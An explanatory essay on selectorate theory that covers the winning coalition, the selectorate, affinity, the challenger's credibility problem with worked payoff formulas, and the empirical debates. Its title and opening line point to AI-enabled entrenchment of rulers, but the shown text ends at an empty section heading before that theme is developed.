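# Selectorate theory's challenger credibility problem and AI-enabled entrenchment of incumbents

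## The selectorate, the winning coalition and affinity

Selectorate theory is a political science account of how rulers stay in office. It assumes that rulers want to keep power and can do so only by satisfying the people whose support they depend on, who may be tens of millions of voters or a handful of generals. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it from the late 1990s. Its central result is that a rival who tries to win those supporters over cannot credibly promise them a lasting place in his own government, so the ruler can keep their support with small rewards. The result bears on AI because AI may come to do much of the work for which rulers now need human supporters.

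*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2005; first published in 2003) asks why leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while others hold on for decades through corruption, war and misery. *Political Instability as a Source of Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2000) compared 487 autocrats with 510 democratic leaders and found that the autocrats lasted 6.70 years on average and the democrats 2.98. A few very long reigns raise the averages (Francis Joseph of Austria lasted more than 67 years), but the median autocrat still lasted nearly twice as long as the median democrat, 3.22 years against 1.69.

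Autocrats last longer than democratic leaders, as one would expect of rulers who can jail their opponents. More surprisingly, autocrats who govern badly can outlast those who govern well. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) compares leaders who depended on few supporters. Those who kept the peace and delivered unusually high growth had a 10 percent chance of lasting 13.5 years. Those whose countries had an unusually large black market in foreign currency, which the paper treats as a sign of favours to insiders, had the same chance of lasting 19 years. The pattern is reversed early on, when the good governors had an even chance of reaching five years and the bad ones of reaching only four. These are correlations, and a ruler who is secure for some other reason may simply feel free to steal. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues wanted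 a mechanism that would explain why bad government could help a ruler survive.

Selectorate theory developed over several years. Two articles appeared in 1999, one on policy failure and political survival and one on why democracies rarely fight each other. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) set out a full mathematical model, and the book followed a year later. In 2011 Bueno de Mesquita and Smith retold the theory for general readers in *The Dictator's Handbook*. The word "selectorate" is older than the theory, and *Power Tool or Dull Blade*, a review article on the theory, discusses the word's original use in the study of authoritarian politics.

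### Who chooses and who is needed

The selectorate is the set of people who have an institutional say in choosing the ruler, and any ruler's supporters come from it. S stands for both the group and its size. The 2003 book, as quoted in Gallagher and Hanson's *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (2013), defines members as people who have the characteristics "institutionally required to choose the government's leadership" and who need those characteristics to get the private benefits the government hands out. Depending on the country, the characteristics may include birth, wealth, special skills, sex or age. Residents who lack them are the disenfranchised.

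A "say" in choosing the leader can be very small. Soviet voters could not vote their leaders out, but selectorate theory still counts nearly all of them in the selectorate, because almost any Soviet citizen had some tiny chance of rising to political prominence. Membership depends on whether the ruler could have picked them.

The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. To unseat the incumbent, a challenger has to draw away enough of her supporters to leave her with fewer than W and assemble at least W supporters of his own. (The authors call the incumbent "she" and the challenger "he".) The 2002 model gives every member of the selectorate equal weight, so a general's support counts for no more than a clerk's.

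Working out W for a real country takes some care because the formal rules can be misleading. A prime minister needs at most half the legislators, and each legislator needs at most half the votes in a district, so the prime minister may need no more than a quarter of the voters. India is a harder case because, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues noted in 2001, a local patron in many constituencies could deliver a bloc of votes. A party leader then had to satisfy the patron and could worry much less about the voters in the bloc.

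### Private goods, public goods and the $1,000 example

Rulers reward support with private goods and public goods. Private goods, such as bribes, state-granted monopolies, protection from the law and access to scarce hard currency, go only to the people the ruler chooses. Public goods, such as national security, property rights, the rule of law and public health, benefit everyone, whether or not they support the ruler.

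Most policies provide a mixture of public and private goods. National defence protects everybody but also enriches contractors, more so when the government gives contracts to friends instead of putting them out to open bidding. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take another example from the political scientist Robert Bates, who studied farm policy in Africa. Many governments there bought all crops through a state board at below the world market price, then offered farmers cheap loans, fertilizer, seed and irrigation to keep production up. The governments could choose which farmers received these subsidies, whereas a higher crop price would have helped every farmer.

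The choice between the two kinds of good depends on W. Suppose a ruler has $1,000 to spend. She can buy a public good worth $20 to every person in the country, or she can divide the money among her supporters. With a winning coalition of 10, each supporter would get $100 in cash, so they all prefer the cash. With a coalition of 100, each would get only $10, so they prefer the public good.

The switch comes at 50 supporters, when each one's share of the cash is $20. The number of people outside the coalition does not affect the choice. In a country of 10,000, the public good would be worth $200,000 in total, but a ruler who needs only 10 supporters would still do better to pay them the $1,000. In the full model, rulers choose a mix of the two goods, and across most systems the share of public goods rises as W grows.

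### Placing regimes by W and S

The two numbers put familiar kinds of government in different places.

| Regime | Selectorate (S) | Winning coalition (W) | W/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass democracy | Large: all citizens with the vote | Large | About one half under simple majority rule, lower in many parliamentary systems |
| One-party state or rigged-election autocracy | Large: party members, or nearly all adults | Small: a few commanders, party chiefs or kinsmen | Close to zero |
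| Monarchy or military junta | Small: nobles, senior officers | Small: some of those nobles or officers | Often well above that of a one-party state |

When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted only of the 197 barons and the pope, who had to choose his successor. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal adult suffrage, so its selectorate was large, but Hussein stayed in power through the Republican Guard and his own clan. In the 1992 American election, Bill Clinton's coalition was the 43 percent who voted for him, or perhaps only as many of them as he needed to beat George Bush's 38 percent.

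One-party states are harder to place than the table suggests. Bueno de Mesquita's 2000 essay treats the Chinese Communist Party, with its tens of millions of members, as the selectorate, whereas the 2001 article counts almost the entire Soviet population. On either definition, though, the winning coalition is a tiny fraction of the selectorate.

That fraction, W/S, matters as well as W. Suppose two rulers each need 10 supporters. One heads a junta and must choose them from 20 senior officers, while the other heads a party and may choose any of its 10 million members. In the $1,000 example, both rulers would pay their supporters in cash because each needs only 10. But an officer in the junta knows that any future ruler will need half of the eligible officers, so he has a fair chance of being chosen again. A supporter in the party who loses his place has almost no chance of getting another,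 so he has much more reason to hold on to it.

A dictator may therefore welcome elections if he controls the result. In a 2011 Carnegie Council talk, *The Dictator's Handbook*, Smith advised aspiring autocrats to rely on as few people as possible and to pick them from the largest possible pool. A rigged election with universal suffrage reminds everyone in office that they can be replaced. Rulers of juntas and theocracies lack this advantage because they can appoint only generals or trained clerics, which leaves them few replacements.

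Selectorate theory does not use W and S to define democracy or autocracy. It treats independent courts and a free press, which most people would include in any description of democracy, as policies that rulers with large coalitions can be expected to supply. That prediction has to be tested, and measuring W and S well enough to test it has proved difficult.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' favourite illustration is Leopold II, who was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personal owner of the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he depended on a popularly elected government, and he backed public works and laws to protect women and children. In the Congo he depended on the Force Publique, a private army that at its peak had 400 European officers and fewer than 20,000 other men, in a country of tens of millions. He used slave labour to extract ivory and rubber, and as many as 10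 million people may have died. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that institutions explain the contrast, because Leopold's character was the same in both places. The case is a weak test because coalition size was not the only difference, and a European king also regarded African subjects in a distant colony differently from Belgians.

### Affinity

So far the members of the selectorate have been interchangeable, so a ruler who needs 10 of them has no reason to prefer any particular 10. Affinity gives the ruler a reason. It is anything other than policy and pay that a member values in having a particular person rule, such as friendship or shared ideology.

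In the 2002 model, a member i of the selectorate receives in each round

V(x, g) + aᵢ

where x is the quantity of public goods, g is the private goods that i personally gets (zero for anyone outside the coalition), and aᵢ is i's affinity for whoever holds office at the end of the round. V rises with both kinds of good, with diminishing returns. The affinities for any one ruler lie at equal steps between −a/2 and a/2. With five people in the selectorate and a = 4, they are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Every ruler faces this same set of values, and rulers differ only in which person has which value. Nobody is more popular overall than anybody else.

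Affinity differs from loyalty, which in this theory is behaviour. A supporter stays loyal because he would lose too much by leaving. A minister may detest the ruler and remain loyal to keep his import monopoly. Affinity also differs from competence. A more competent ruler would get more goods out of the same budget, which would benefit all of his supporters, while affinity varies from one person to the next. The 2002 model leaves competence out by giving the incumbent and the challenger the same resources and the same price for public goods.

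Selectorate theory deliberately keeps affinity small by letting a shrink towards zero. If affinity were large enough, a ruler could keep her friends' support without paying them, and W and S would hardly matter. Even a small affinity affects whom the ruler chooses, because supporters with a higher affinity for her cost slightly less to keep. She therefore fills her coalition with the W people whose affinity for her is highest.

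Her ability to do this depends on what people know. The model assumes that everyone knows the affinities for the incumbent, but that nobody, including the challenger, knows the affinities for the challenger until he has taken power. Until then, every possible ranking is equally likely. In each round, the incumbent names her coalition and what she will provide, the challenger responds with his own coalition and offer, and the selectorate chooses between them. If the challenger wins, his affinities become known and he enters the next round as the incumbent.

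Assuming full knowledge on one side and none on the other is a simplification. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that in reality a new ruler takes years to learn who his friends are. In a Harvard Growth Lab talk, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita described a more gradual process in which rulers reshuffle their coalitions and drop people they come to distrust. The assumption fits an outsider better and looks least plausible for a challenger who has served beside the incumbent's supporters for 20 years, since they may have a good idea of where they would stand with him.

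This difference in knowledge creates the challenger credibility problem, also called the challenger's commitment problem. A challenger needs some of the incumbent's supporters to win, but once in power he will want to fill his coalition with whoever turns out to have the highest affinity for him, and he cannot commit in advance to keeping the people who helped him. The incumbent has already chosen her favourites, so they can expect her to keep rewarding them, while the challenger can offer them only a chance of reward.

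## Why a challenger's promise of a lasting place is not believed

In a simple example, a country has a selectorate of 100 people, a winning coalition of 10 and a budget of 1,000 per round. The example assumes for now that rulers hand out only private goods. The incumbent moves first, naming the 10 people with the highest affinity for her and what she will pay them. The challenger then names 10 backers of his own. Nine can be outsiders, who get no private goods from the incumbent and so lose none by backing him. The tenth has to come from her coalition, and the challenger approaches the member who likes her least. The incumbent needs all 10 members to stay in power, so she falls if this one defects.

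A challenger who loses leaves the game for good, so he offers as much as he can. In the equilibrium in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' 2002 article, he offers to spend the whole budget of 1,000, or 100 for each backer. If supporters cared only about the current round, the incumbent would have to spend the whole budget to match him. She can spend far less because they also care about later rounds, for which the challenger can offer very little. In the Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita described the challenger's offer as a chance to "rob the palace blind" today, followed by an income that may never arrive.

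### Why a new ruler drops his backers

Suppose the supporter defects and the challenger wins. In the model, the new ruler always pays the 100 he promised for the first round. From the next round he is the incumbent and the affinities for him are known, so like his predecessor he picks the 10 people who rank highest. A member of the transition coalition, the group that brought him to power, keeps his place only if he is among those 10.

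The challenger would like to promise his backers more than this, since the promise would help him win. He can't do so credibly because the model is solved for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which a player's strategy may depend on the current state of the game but not on how the players got there. The state here is the set of affinities for the current ruler. Once the challenger is in power, neither who helped him nor what he promised them affects whom he chooses for his coalition. His backers likewise can't credibly promise to keep supporting him once they have learned their affinity for him.

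This is a strong assumption. If supporters could remember how a ruler had treated his allies and punish him for it, he might have good reason to keep his promises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues acknowledge that repeated games usually have many equilibria when players can respond to past actions.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, describes a broader form of the problem. A leader needs many helpers to win power but may not need them to enjoy it, so he is tempted to withhold what he owes them. Myerson notes that supporters' trust in a new leader is crucial in selectorate theory too. But Myerson's ruler saves money by cheating his supporters, unless they have a court in which they can jointly hold him to account. The new ruler in the 2002 model saves nothing by cheating, because he has to pay 10 people in any case and only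 decides which 10.

A potential defector therefore has to estimate his chance of being among them. Because every ranking is equally likely, with 10 places and 100 candidates his retention probability is

q = W/S = 10/100 = 0.1

Helping the challenger win does not improve a supporter's chance of keeping a place, which is W/S. The risk of exclusion is 1 − W/S, or 90 percent in this example. One sentence of the 2002 article mistakenly gives this risk as W/S, but the article later gives it correctly.

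Rulers do drop people who helped them. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita 2026) gives the examples of Kim Jong Un and Fidel Castro. Kim ousted his uncle Jang Song-thaek, who had been instrumental in bringing him to power, about a year after consolidating his rule. Of the 21 ministers in Castro's first cabinet, two were out by the end of 1959 and Castro replaced four more in 1960, so 15 remained after two years. If ministers are a fair sample of a coalition, that is a much smaller purge than the 2002 model implies for a country where W/S is close to zero. The 2026 paper builds slower reshuffling into the model.

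### What the incumbent has to pay

The incumbent keeps her coalition if the supporter whom the challenger approaches does at least as well by staying. If the supporter stays, he gets a reward from her in every round. If he defects, he gets one large payment, then has a W/S chance of receiving a reward in every later round from the new ruler. The per-round reward is the same size in both cases, because the challenger will face the same problem once in office and will spend no more than she does.

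To simplify the calculation, suppose again that there are only private goods, that each extra unit of reward is worth as much as the last, and that affinities are too small to affect the result. Let R be the budget and m the amount the incumbent spends per round, so that each supporter gets m/W. The discount factor δ is the value today of a reward of 1 in the next round. A reward of 1 in every round is worth 1/(1 − δ) if it starts now and δ/(1 − δ) if it starts in the next round.

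The supporter's payoff from staying is

(m/W) × 1/(1 − δ)

and his payoff from defecting is

R/W + q × (m/W) × δ/(1 − δ)

The incumbent wants to spend as little as possible, so she sets m at the level where the two are equal. Multiplying both sides by W(1 − δ) gives

m = (1 − δ)R + δqm

and therefore

m = (1 − δ)R / (1 − δq)

With R = 1,000, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the incumbent spends 100/0.91, or about 110, per round on her 10 supporters and keeps about 890. Each supporter gets about 11 per round, a stream worth about 110 to him. If he defects, he gets 100 from the challenger now, plus a one-in-ten chance of a later stream worth about 99, which also comes to about 110. The tie is assumed to go to the incumbent, since she could always add a penny and the challenger has nothing left to add.

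Now suppose that challengers could bind themselves to keep their backers, so that q = 1. The supporter would expect the same future from either side and would compare only their offers for the current round. The incumbent would then have to spend all 1,000. In this example, she therefore keeps about 890 per round only because the challenger's promise is not credible.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, arrange the condition in a way that shows where her advantage comes from. With simple linear rewards, a supporter stays if

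reward now + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) × private goods per round ≥ challenger's offer now

In the example, this is 11 + 9 × 0.9 × 11, or about 100. The supporter already has 11, and he can expect to lose the other 89 if he defects.

How much the incumbent must spend depends on what the challenger cannot promise. The lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* use a one-round version in which even the first payment is uncertain, because each member of the selectorate has a W/S chance of being in the coalition that the winner pays. With private goods only, the incumbent then has to spend (W/S) × R. That is 100 in the example, close to the 110 of the repeated game, but with a selectorate of 20 it is 500, compared with 182 in the repeated game. The amounts differ because a defector in the slides' version has an even chance of sharing the whole budget, while in the repeated game he has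 an even chance of a place under a ruler who by then spends as little as the last one.

The slides also show how the credibility problem can affect what a challenger offers. Suppose a public good costs 50 and is worth 1 to each person. The incumbent does better to divide the 50 among her 10 supporters, who then get 5 each. The challenger cannot say who will get his favours, so 50 spent on private goods is worth only 0.5 to each of the 100 people in the selectorate, and he does better to offer the public good. This difference does not arise in the 2002 model, where the challenger's backers are sure of their first payment.

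### What makes loyalty cheap

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use the term "loyalty norm" for supporters' reluctance to defect. It comes from both the risk of losing future private goods and the size of that loss. The table applies the simplified formula to a budget of 1,000 to show how the incumbent's costs change.

| Case | q | Each supporter gets | Incumbent spends | Incumbent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
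| Base example: W = 10, S = 100, δ = 0.9 | 0.1 | 11 | 110 | 890 |
| Small selectorate: S = 20 | 0.5 | 18 | 182 | 818 |
| Huge selectorate: S = 1 million | 0.00001 | 10 | 100 | 900 |
| Larger coalition: W = 50 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 182 | 818 |
| Less patient supporters: δ = 0.5 | 0.1 | 53 | 526 | 474 |
| Challengers can bind themselves | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |

A larger selectorate lowers what the incumbent must pay for loyalty, because a defector faces more competition for a place, but most of the saving comes early. Expanding the selectorate from 20 to 100 saves her 72 per round, while going from 100 to a million saves only another 10. The saving levels off because a defector still gets the one large payment, however slim his prospects of a lasting place, and the incumbent has to make up for that. Smith's advice to dictators to choose from the largest possible pool is sound in this version of the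 model, but a ruler with 10 candidates for every place already has nearly all of the benefit.

Supporters' patience also helps the incumbent. Studies of cooperation usually find that people do better together when they care about the future, but here patient supporters get less, because they put more weight on the steady income they might lose and less on the challenger's large payment. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that for citizens "patience is not a virtue". When δ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the incumbent's costs rise almost fivefold, far more than when the selectorate shrinks to 20. The saving of 890 in the base example therefore depends heavily on the choice of δ and is not an estimate for any real country.

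With a larger coalition, the incumbent must give a supporter more to keep him loyal, for two reasons. A larger coalition raises W/S, so a defector has a better chance of a place under the new ruler. It also leads rulers to provide more public goods, which people continue to enjoy after they lose their place. The table omits this second effect because it covers only private goods. Suppose instead that public goods make up four-fifths of the value a supporter gets from any incumbent. If he defects and the new ruler drops him, he loses only the remaining fifth. With q = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the incumbent now has to give him benefits worth about 38 to match an offer worth 100, compared with 11 when all benefits were private. If all benefits were public goods, he would lose nothing by being excluded, and the incumbent would have to match the challenger's offer in full.

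The incumbent wants a small coalition and a large selectorate, while her supporters want a small selectorate because it forces her to pay them more. Whether they also want a larger coalition depends on its current size. When the coalition (W) grows from 10 to 50 in the table, she spends more in total but each member gets much less, so existing members would rather keep newcomers out. In the full model, which includes public goods, members' welfare also falls at first as the coalition grows. Past a certain size it rises again, because the incumbent has to spend more and a defector's prospects improve. On this account, a king's courtiers could eventually turn against him and press for a larger coalition once their own privileges have shrunk.

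These results hold when W is no more than about half of S, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues believe is the usual case. Above that, the incumbent can survive more easily, by paying only enough supporters to deny the challenger a winning coalition. If the challenger needs 60 backers out of 100, the incumbent can stop him by keeping 41. If he needs 70, she needs only 31. A larger W then reduces what she must spend to stay in power, and the effects of W and S reverse. The effect of patience stays the same.

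### How little affinity is needed

Affinity does not appear in the spending formula, but it gives the new ruler a reason to replace his backers. Without it, he would be indifferent between the 10 people who helped him and any other 10, and would have no reason to break his promise. Even a tiny preference is enough to decide between them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use affinity the same way in their 2008 paper, where it matters only when everything else is equal.

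When affinities are very small, the 2002 model has an equilibrium for every possible set of W supporters, in which the ruler keeps that set in every round. With 10 places and 100 candidates, there are about 17 trillion such equilibria. The 2002 paper selects the one in which the ruler keeps the candidates for whom she has the highest affinity. Small affinities don't imply this selection, but it is sensible because the ruler likes that equilibrium best.

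What people know about affinity matters more than how strong it is. A supporter who was sure that he was one of the challenger's 10 favourites would not fear exclusion, and the incumbent would have to give him much more to keep his support. *Building Blocks of Politics*, a non-technical overview of the 2003 book, applies this to deposed rulers. A former ruler can make credible promises that an unknown rival cannot, because his old supporters already know how much he favours them. His successor therefore has a reason to kill or exile him, and that reason is strongest where the coalition is small and the selectorate large.

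### From cheap loyalty to long tenure

In the basic model, incumbents never fall. The challenger can offer no more than the whole budget, and the incumbent can and does match the value of any offer he makes. A leader who must spend 900 of her budget of 1,000 is therefore as safe as one who must spend 110. This means the model alone cannot explain why autocrats last longer than democratic leaders.

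To explain why rulers who can buy loyalty cheaply stay in power longer, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add the assumption that unspent resources help a ruler in a crisis. If each of 10 supporters suddenly needs another 30 to stay loyal, a ruler who normally keeps 890 can pay the extra 300, but one who keeps only 100 cannot. In 2002 they presented this as speculation, but by 2008 Bueno de Mesquita and Smith were calling a ruler's discretionary resources "a convenient metric of leader survival".

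Without the added assumption that an incumbent can use her reserve to survive a crisis, a fall in W/S makes her richer but no safer. The assumption is plausible, but she is also free to steal that money or spend it on pet projects, which would leave less for a crisis. The basic model also contains no crises, so it cannot show how large a reserve she would need or how often she would need it.

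## Evidence for the result and objections to its assumptions

Most empirical studies of selectorate theory test whether countries with larger winning coalitions provide more public goods, or whether their leaders leave office sooner. Either finding would support the theory as a whole but would be weak evidence for the challenger credibility problem. Small coalitions make private goods a cheap way to buy support even if challengers keep every promise, and dictators may last longer simply because they can jail their opponents. Only a few studies provide evidence on the credibility problem itself, and that evidence is indirect.

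### Measuring W and S

Nobody can count every ruler's essential supporters, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built a rough index for their 2003 book, drawing mainly on Polity, a dataset that scores countries on how democratic they are. A country's W score rises by a quarter of a point for each of four features: a civilian government, a chief executive who did not inherit the post or win it unopposed, open recruitment to that post, and stable competition between parties. W can therefore take five values from 0 to 1. S can take only three, which depend on how the country chooses its legislature, if it has one. The book calls the measures "crude and primitive", and they cannot distinguish a ruler who needs 12 officers from one who needs 200.

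A worse problem with using the index to test credibility is that W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99 in the data from *The Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008). Regressions on those data therefore cannot show whether a ruler is secure because she has few supporters to reward (a small W) or because those supporters fear exclusion (a small W/S).

*Power Tool or Dull Blade* questions whether the concepts apply to many autocracies, because formal rules for transferring power there may be absent or meaningless. If no rule fixes how many supporters a ruler needs, neither researchers nor a general who is thinking of defecting can work out W/S. The general might still have a rough idea of his chances, which is all the argument needs, but the exact formula is then less plausible as a description of his reasoning.

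### Coalition size and public goods

The 2003 book reports dozens of regressions in which countries with larger coalitions do better on outcomes such as civil liberties, public health and economic growth. Those countries are also more democratic (coalition size, W, has a correlation of about 0.8 with the democracy score), so the book needed to show that coalition size matters apart from the rest of democracy. It tried to do this in an unusual way, using W and S to predict each country's democracy score and putting only the unpredicted remainder into the main regression. That remainder has no correlation with W, so the regression attributes to W everything that W and democracy have in common, exactly as it would if democracy were left out.

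Clarke and Stone reran the regressions in the book's two main chapters on policy, using the original control variables in place of the remainders. For government spending, the coefficient on W went from 2.32 to −4.47, so larger coalitions were now associated with lower spending. Of the 70 coefficients on coalition size, 28 lost statistical significance and 5 others were significant with the opposite sign. The book's method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70 cases. Under that method, estimated life expectancy was nearly 13.5 years higher with the largest coalitions than with the smallest, more than four times the difference Clarke and Stone estimated.

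Morrow and his co-authors replied the same year in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*. They accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. W consists largely of components of the democracy score, so a regression that includes both estimates the effect of coalition size while holding most of coalition size fixed. They controlled instead for the part of the score that W leaves out, which measures constraints on the chief executive. In these regressions, W had the predicted sign and was statistically significant for 28 of 31 public and private goods.

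The reply preserves the correlation between W and good policy, but it can't show that the number of supporters is the cause. Party competition, one of the four features in the index, could improve policy in other ways. Some of the outcomes also overlap with the index. Hanson and Gallagher (2012), in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, note that the theory treats political rights as a public good, so it predicts political rights in countries where many people already have a say in choosing the ruler. Most democracies also have similar values of W and S, as *Selectorate Theory in Hybrid Regimes* notes, so the theory mostly explains an already established gap between democracies and autocracies.

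Hanson and Gallagher also look at East Asia, where Taiwan and South Korea grew rich under small coalitions while North Korea, also under one, declined into famine. China after 1978 and Vietnam after 1986 changed their economic policies drastically without a matching change in measured W or S. Hanson and Gallagher attribute the differences to who was in the coalition and what those people wanted. Selectorate theory is meant to describe only broad tendencies, and these are a few cases from one region, but they are large and important exceptions.

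### Coalition size and survival

Clarke and Stone did not re-estimate the analysis in the book's chapter on leader survival. According to that chapter, leaders with large coalitions face a high and fairly constant risk of losing office, while the risk for leaders with small coalitions starts high and falls with time. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, find the same pattern in newer data on about 3,200 leaders. Leaders in the largest-coalition systems are the least likely to lose office in their first year, but by the tenth year, those in systems with a W of one half or less are the most likely to still be in power.

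Leaders' mean tenure is 5.24 years in the systems with the smallest coalitions and 3.09 years in those with the largest, and the medians are 2.36 and 1.56 years. But median tenure doesn't fall steadily as coalitions grow. It is shortest, at 1.32 years, one step up from the bottom of the scale. Term limits don't seem to explain the overall pattern, since Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found similar main results when they excluded leaders subject to them.

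We would expect the risk of removal to fall over time if supporters grow surer of their places. But we would see the same pattern if some dictators were stronger than others and each faced a constant risk. The weak ones would be removed early, and the survivors would look safer every year even though nobody's position had improved.

### Tests closer to the mechanism

The closest test of the mechanism uses rulers' illnesses. A ruler can't pay her supporters after she dies. If they expect her to die soon, they will face a new ruler's reshuffle whether they stay loyal or not, so fear of exclusion no longer keeps them with her. In the previous section's example, there are 10 supporters, a selectorate of 100 and a budget of 1,000. If the incumbent has an even chance of dying before the next round, and will be safe after that if she survives, she has to spend about 555 this round to keep her supporters,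 compared with 110 if she is healthy.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith classified the deaths of 1,048 leaders who died in office or within ten years of leaving it. They attributed 446 to chronic illnesses such as cancer, which close advisers would probably have noticed. This let them distinguish leaders whose approaching death was foreseeable from those who were just as close to death but showed no warning signs. A leader's expected death made her overthrow much more likely, especially where the coalition was small.

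Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that economic growth rose as rulers approached death. Selectorate theory predicts that a sick ruler will spend more on rewards, which should help growth. If sick rulers fell because they governed badly, growth should have declined. The finding is good evidence that supporters stay for the sake of future rewards, but it doesn't show that challengers drop the people who help them. Supporters of a dying ruler might defect just to install their own candidate before somebody else does.

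Melnick and colleagues take up how coalitions change over a ruler's tenure. Their model drops the assumption that a new ruler learns at once whom she likes. A share a₀ of potential supporters are people she will turn out to favour, and in each round she has a chance d of recognising any supporter who is not one of them, whom she then replaces. After t rounds, the share of her coalition that she favours is

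aₜ = a₀ / [a₀ + (1 − a₀)(1 − d)ᵗ]

and a supporter's risk of losing his place in that round is d(1 − aₜ). If a₀ is one half and d is 0.3, the risk starts at 15 percent, falls to about 4 percent after five rounds and is below 1 percent after ten. Supporters who have lasted that long have a lot to lose, so the ruler can pay them less and still be safer than before. They also become more willing to suppress an uprising, which gives her less reason to please the public.

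To test this, Melnick and colleagues used data from 165 countries between 1970 and 2019, covering nearly 7,000 country-years. They measured private goods by expert ratings of corruption and public goods by how equally political groups have access to public services. Their index of total rewards adds freedom of assembly to these two measures and runs from 0 to 3. Between a ruler's first and tenth year, the index falls by about 0.04, roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, and the share of private goods rises slightly. Coalition size (W) matters much more. Moving it from 0.4 to 0.8 on a newer 0-to-1 scale raises the index by about 0.33.

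The theory is about how one ruler changes over time, so the most relevant regressions compare different years of the same leader's rule. In those, the decline in freedom of assembly and the increase in torture remain statistically significant. The results for total rewards, public goods and the private share keep their direction but lose significance. This is a demanding test because most leaders last only a few years, but the evidence for the central prediction is weaker than the main results suggest. Gilli and Li (2021) offer another explanation for why dictators' policies worsen, which is that members of the selectorate differ in what they know about the dictator. Melnick and colleagues also measure only what rulers provide, not which supporters they keep.

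In an experiment, Bausch (2015) found that people who supported a leader with a small coalition received more private goods in later rounds than people who had not. Supporters of leaders with large coalitions got no such benefit. Small-coalition leaders also kept more for themselves over time, which fits the idea that they can gradually give supporters less and still keep them loyal. But the benefit to past supporters is a problem for the 2002 model, in which past support has no effect on whom a ruler rewards. If real rulers favour people who have backed them before, members of a challenger's transition coalition have less reason to fear being dropped once the challenger takes power than the model implies.

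None of these studies directly tests the result, which would mean following the people who bring rulers to power and comparing W/S with the share who keep their places.

### Can a challenger bind himself?

Myerson's model suggests that challengers can sometimes make believable promises if they have a court. In the model, a leader without a court can recruit only limited support, so a serious challenger would already have a council or a party to serve as one.

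A ruling party may serve the same purpose, since it can give out careers by its own rules and outlive any one leader. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* argues that party autocracies are more stable than military ones, even though all dictators want to stay in office and take as much as they can. But a stable regime can still have an insecure leader. If the party protects its members' careers whoever leads it, a rival inside the party can offer them something close to a lasting place. The leader then loses much of her advantage over him, while the party may become harder for outsiders to overthrow.

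Selectorate theorists can reply that these arrangements have to work after the challenger controls the army and the treasury. By then he can pack the council or stop convening it. The members he keeps may not want to punish him for dropping others, unless they think they will be next. Reputation has the same weakness, because it deters a ruler only if his remaining supporters treat one broken promise as a threat to themselves. So a council binds a challenger only when its members can still act together against him, which is much more likely in some regimes than in others.

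A challenger can also be credible without any institution. The 2002 model makes supporters interchangeable, so a new ruler can replace any of them without losing anything. Hanson and Gallagher object to this because coalition members' preferences, skills and command of troops shape policy. A general whose division nobody else can control doesn't need a promise, because the new ruler has to keep him.

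### What if supporters know the challenger?

The model treats every challenger as a stranger, but successful challengers are usually insiders, such as fellow generals. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted about 300 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War, and regime insiders removed roughly two-thirds of them. Insiders also have access to soldiers, so the count doesn't prove that familiarity made their promises believable.

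Familiarity with the challenger can make supporters more or less loyal to the incumbent. Those who know that he dislikes them have no hope of a lasting place in his coalition, so they are more loyal than before. But in the example, an old friend of his who is sure of a place costs the incumbent 100 this round instead of 11. She can afford several such friends, but 10 would take her whole budget.

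The incumbent may not know which members of her coalition are the challenger's friends, and one defector is enough to bring her down. But friendship before a coup may not reliably predict what happens after it. Melnick and colleagues argue that rulers reassure supporters until the moment they replace them, and that supporters pretend too.

### Incumbents break promises too

A supporter who stays also runs a risk, because the incumbent may purge him. His loyalty depends on how much better his chance of a lasting place is under her than under the challenger. If she has only just taken power and he has an even chance of surviving her first reshuffle, in the example she must spend about 604 this round instead of 110. If his chances are no better with her than with the challenger, she has no advantage.

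This objection seriously weakens the basic model, which assumes the incumbent has already chosen her favourites and never changes her mind. The life-cycle model largely answers it by making new rulers vulnerable and established ones secure. But that model still assumes that an established ruler has less and less reason to purge. A ruler who grows more suspicious with age, or who removes competent subordinates because they could replace her, would keep her supporters insecure for as long as she ruled.

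### Loyalty without affinity

Supporters may stay loyal because they expect the incumbent to win and to punish anyone who backed her rival. The economist Nicola Persico has offered an explanation along these lines, which does not depend on affinity or on challengers breaking their promises. Even if every challenger could guarantee his backers a place for life, a minister would refuse to join a plot he expected to fail, and if all the ministers reason this way, the plot fails.

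In the basic selectorate model, a single defector decides the outcome and so never ends up on the losing side. The model therefore can't explain loyalty by the fear of joining a failed challenge, though real plotters usually need many people to act together. The evidence from illness doesn't show which explanation is right, because news that a ruler is dying lowers both the value of her future rewards and everyone's confidence that she will survive in office. Both explanations can be true at once, but a challenger needs some way to guarantee supporters places in his coalition if the problem is credibility, and needs to convince enough people that others will join him if it is fear.

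### How much credibility a challenger needs

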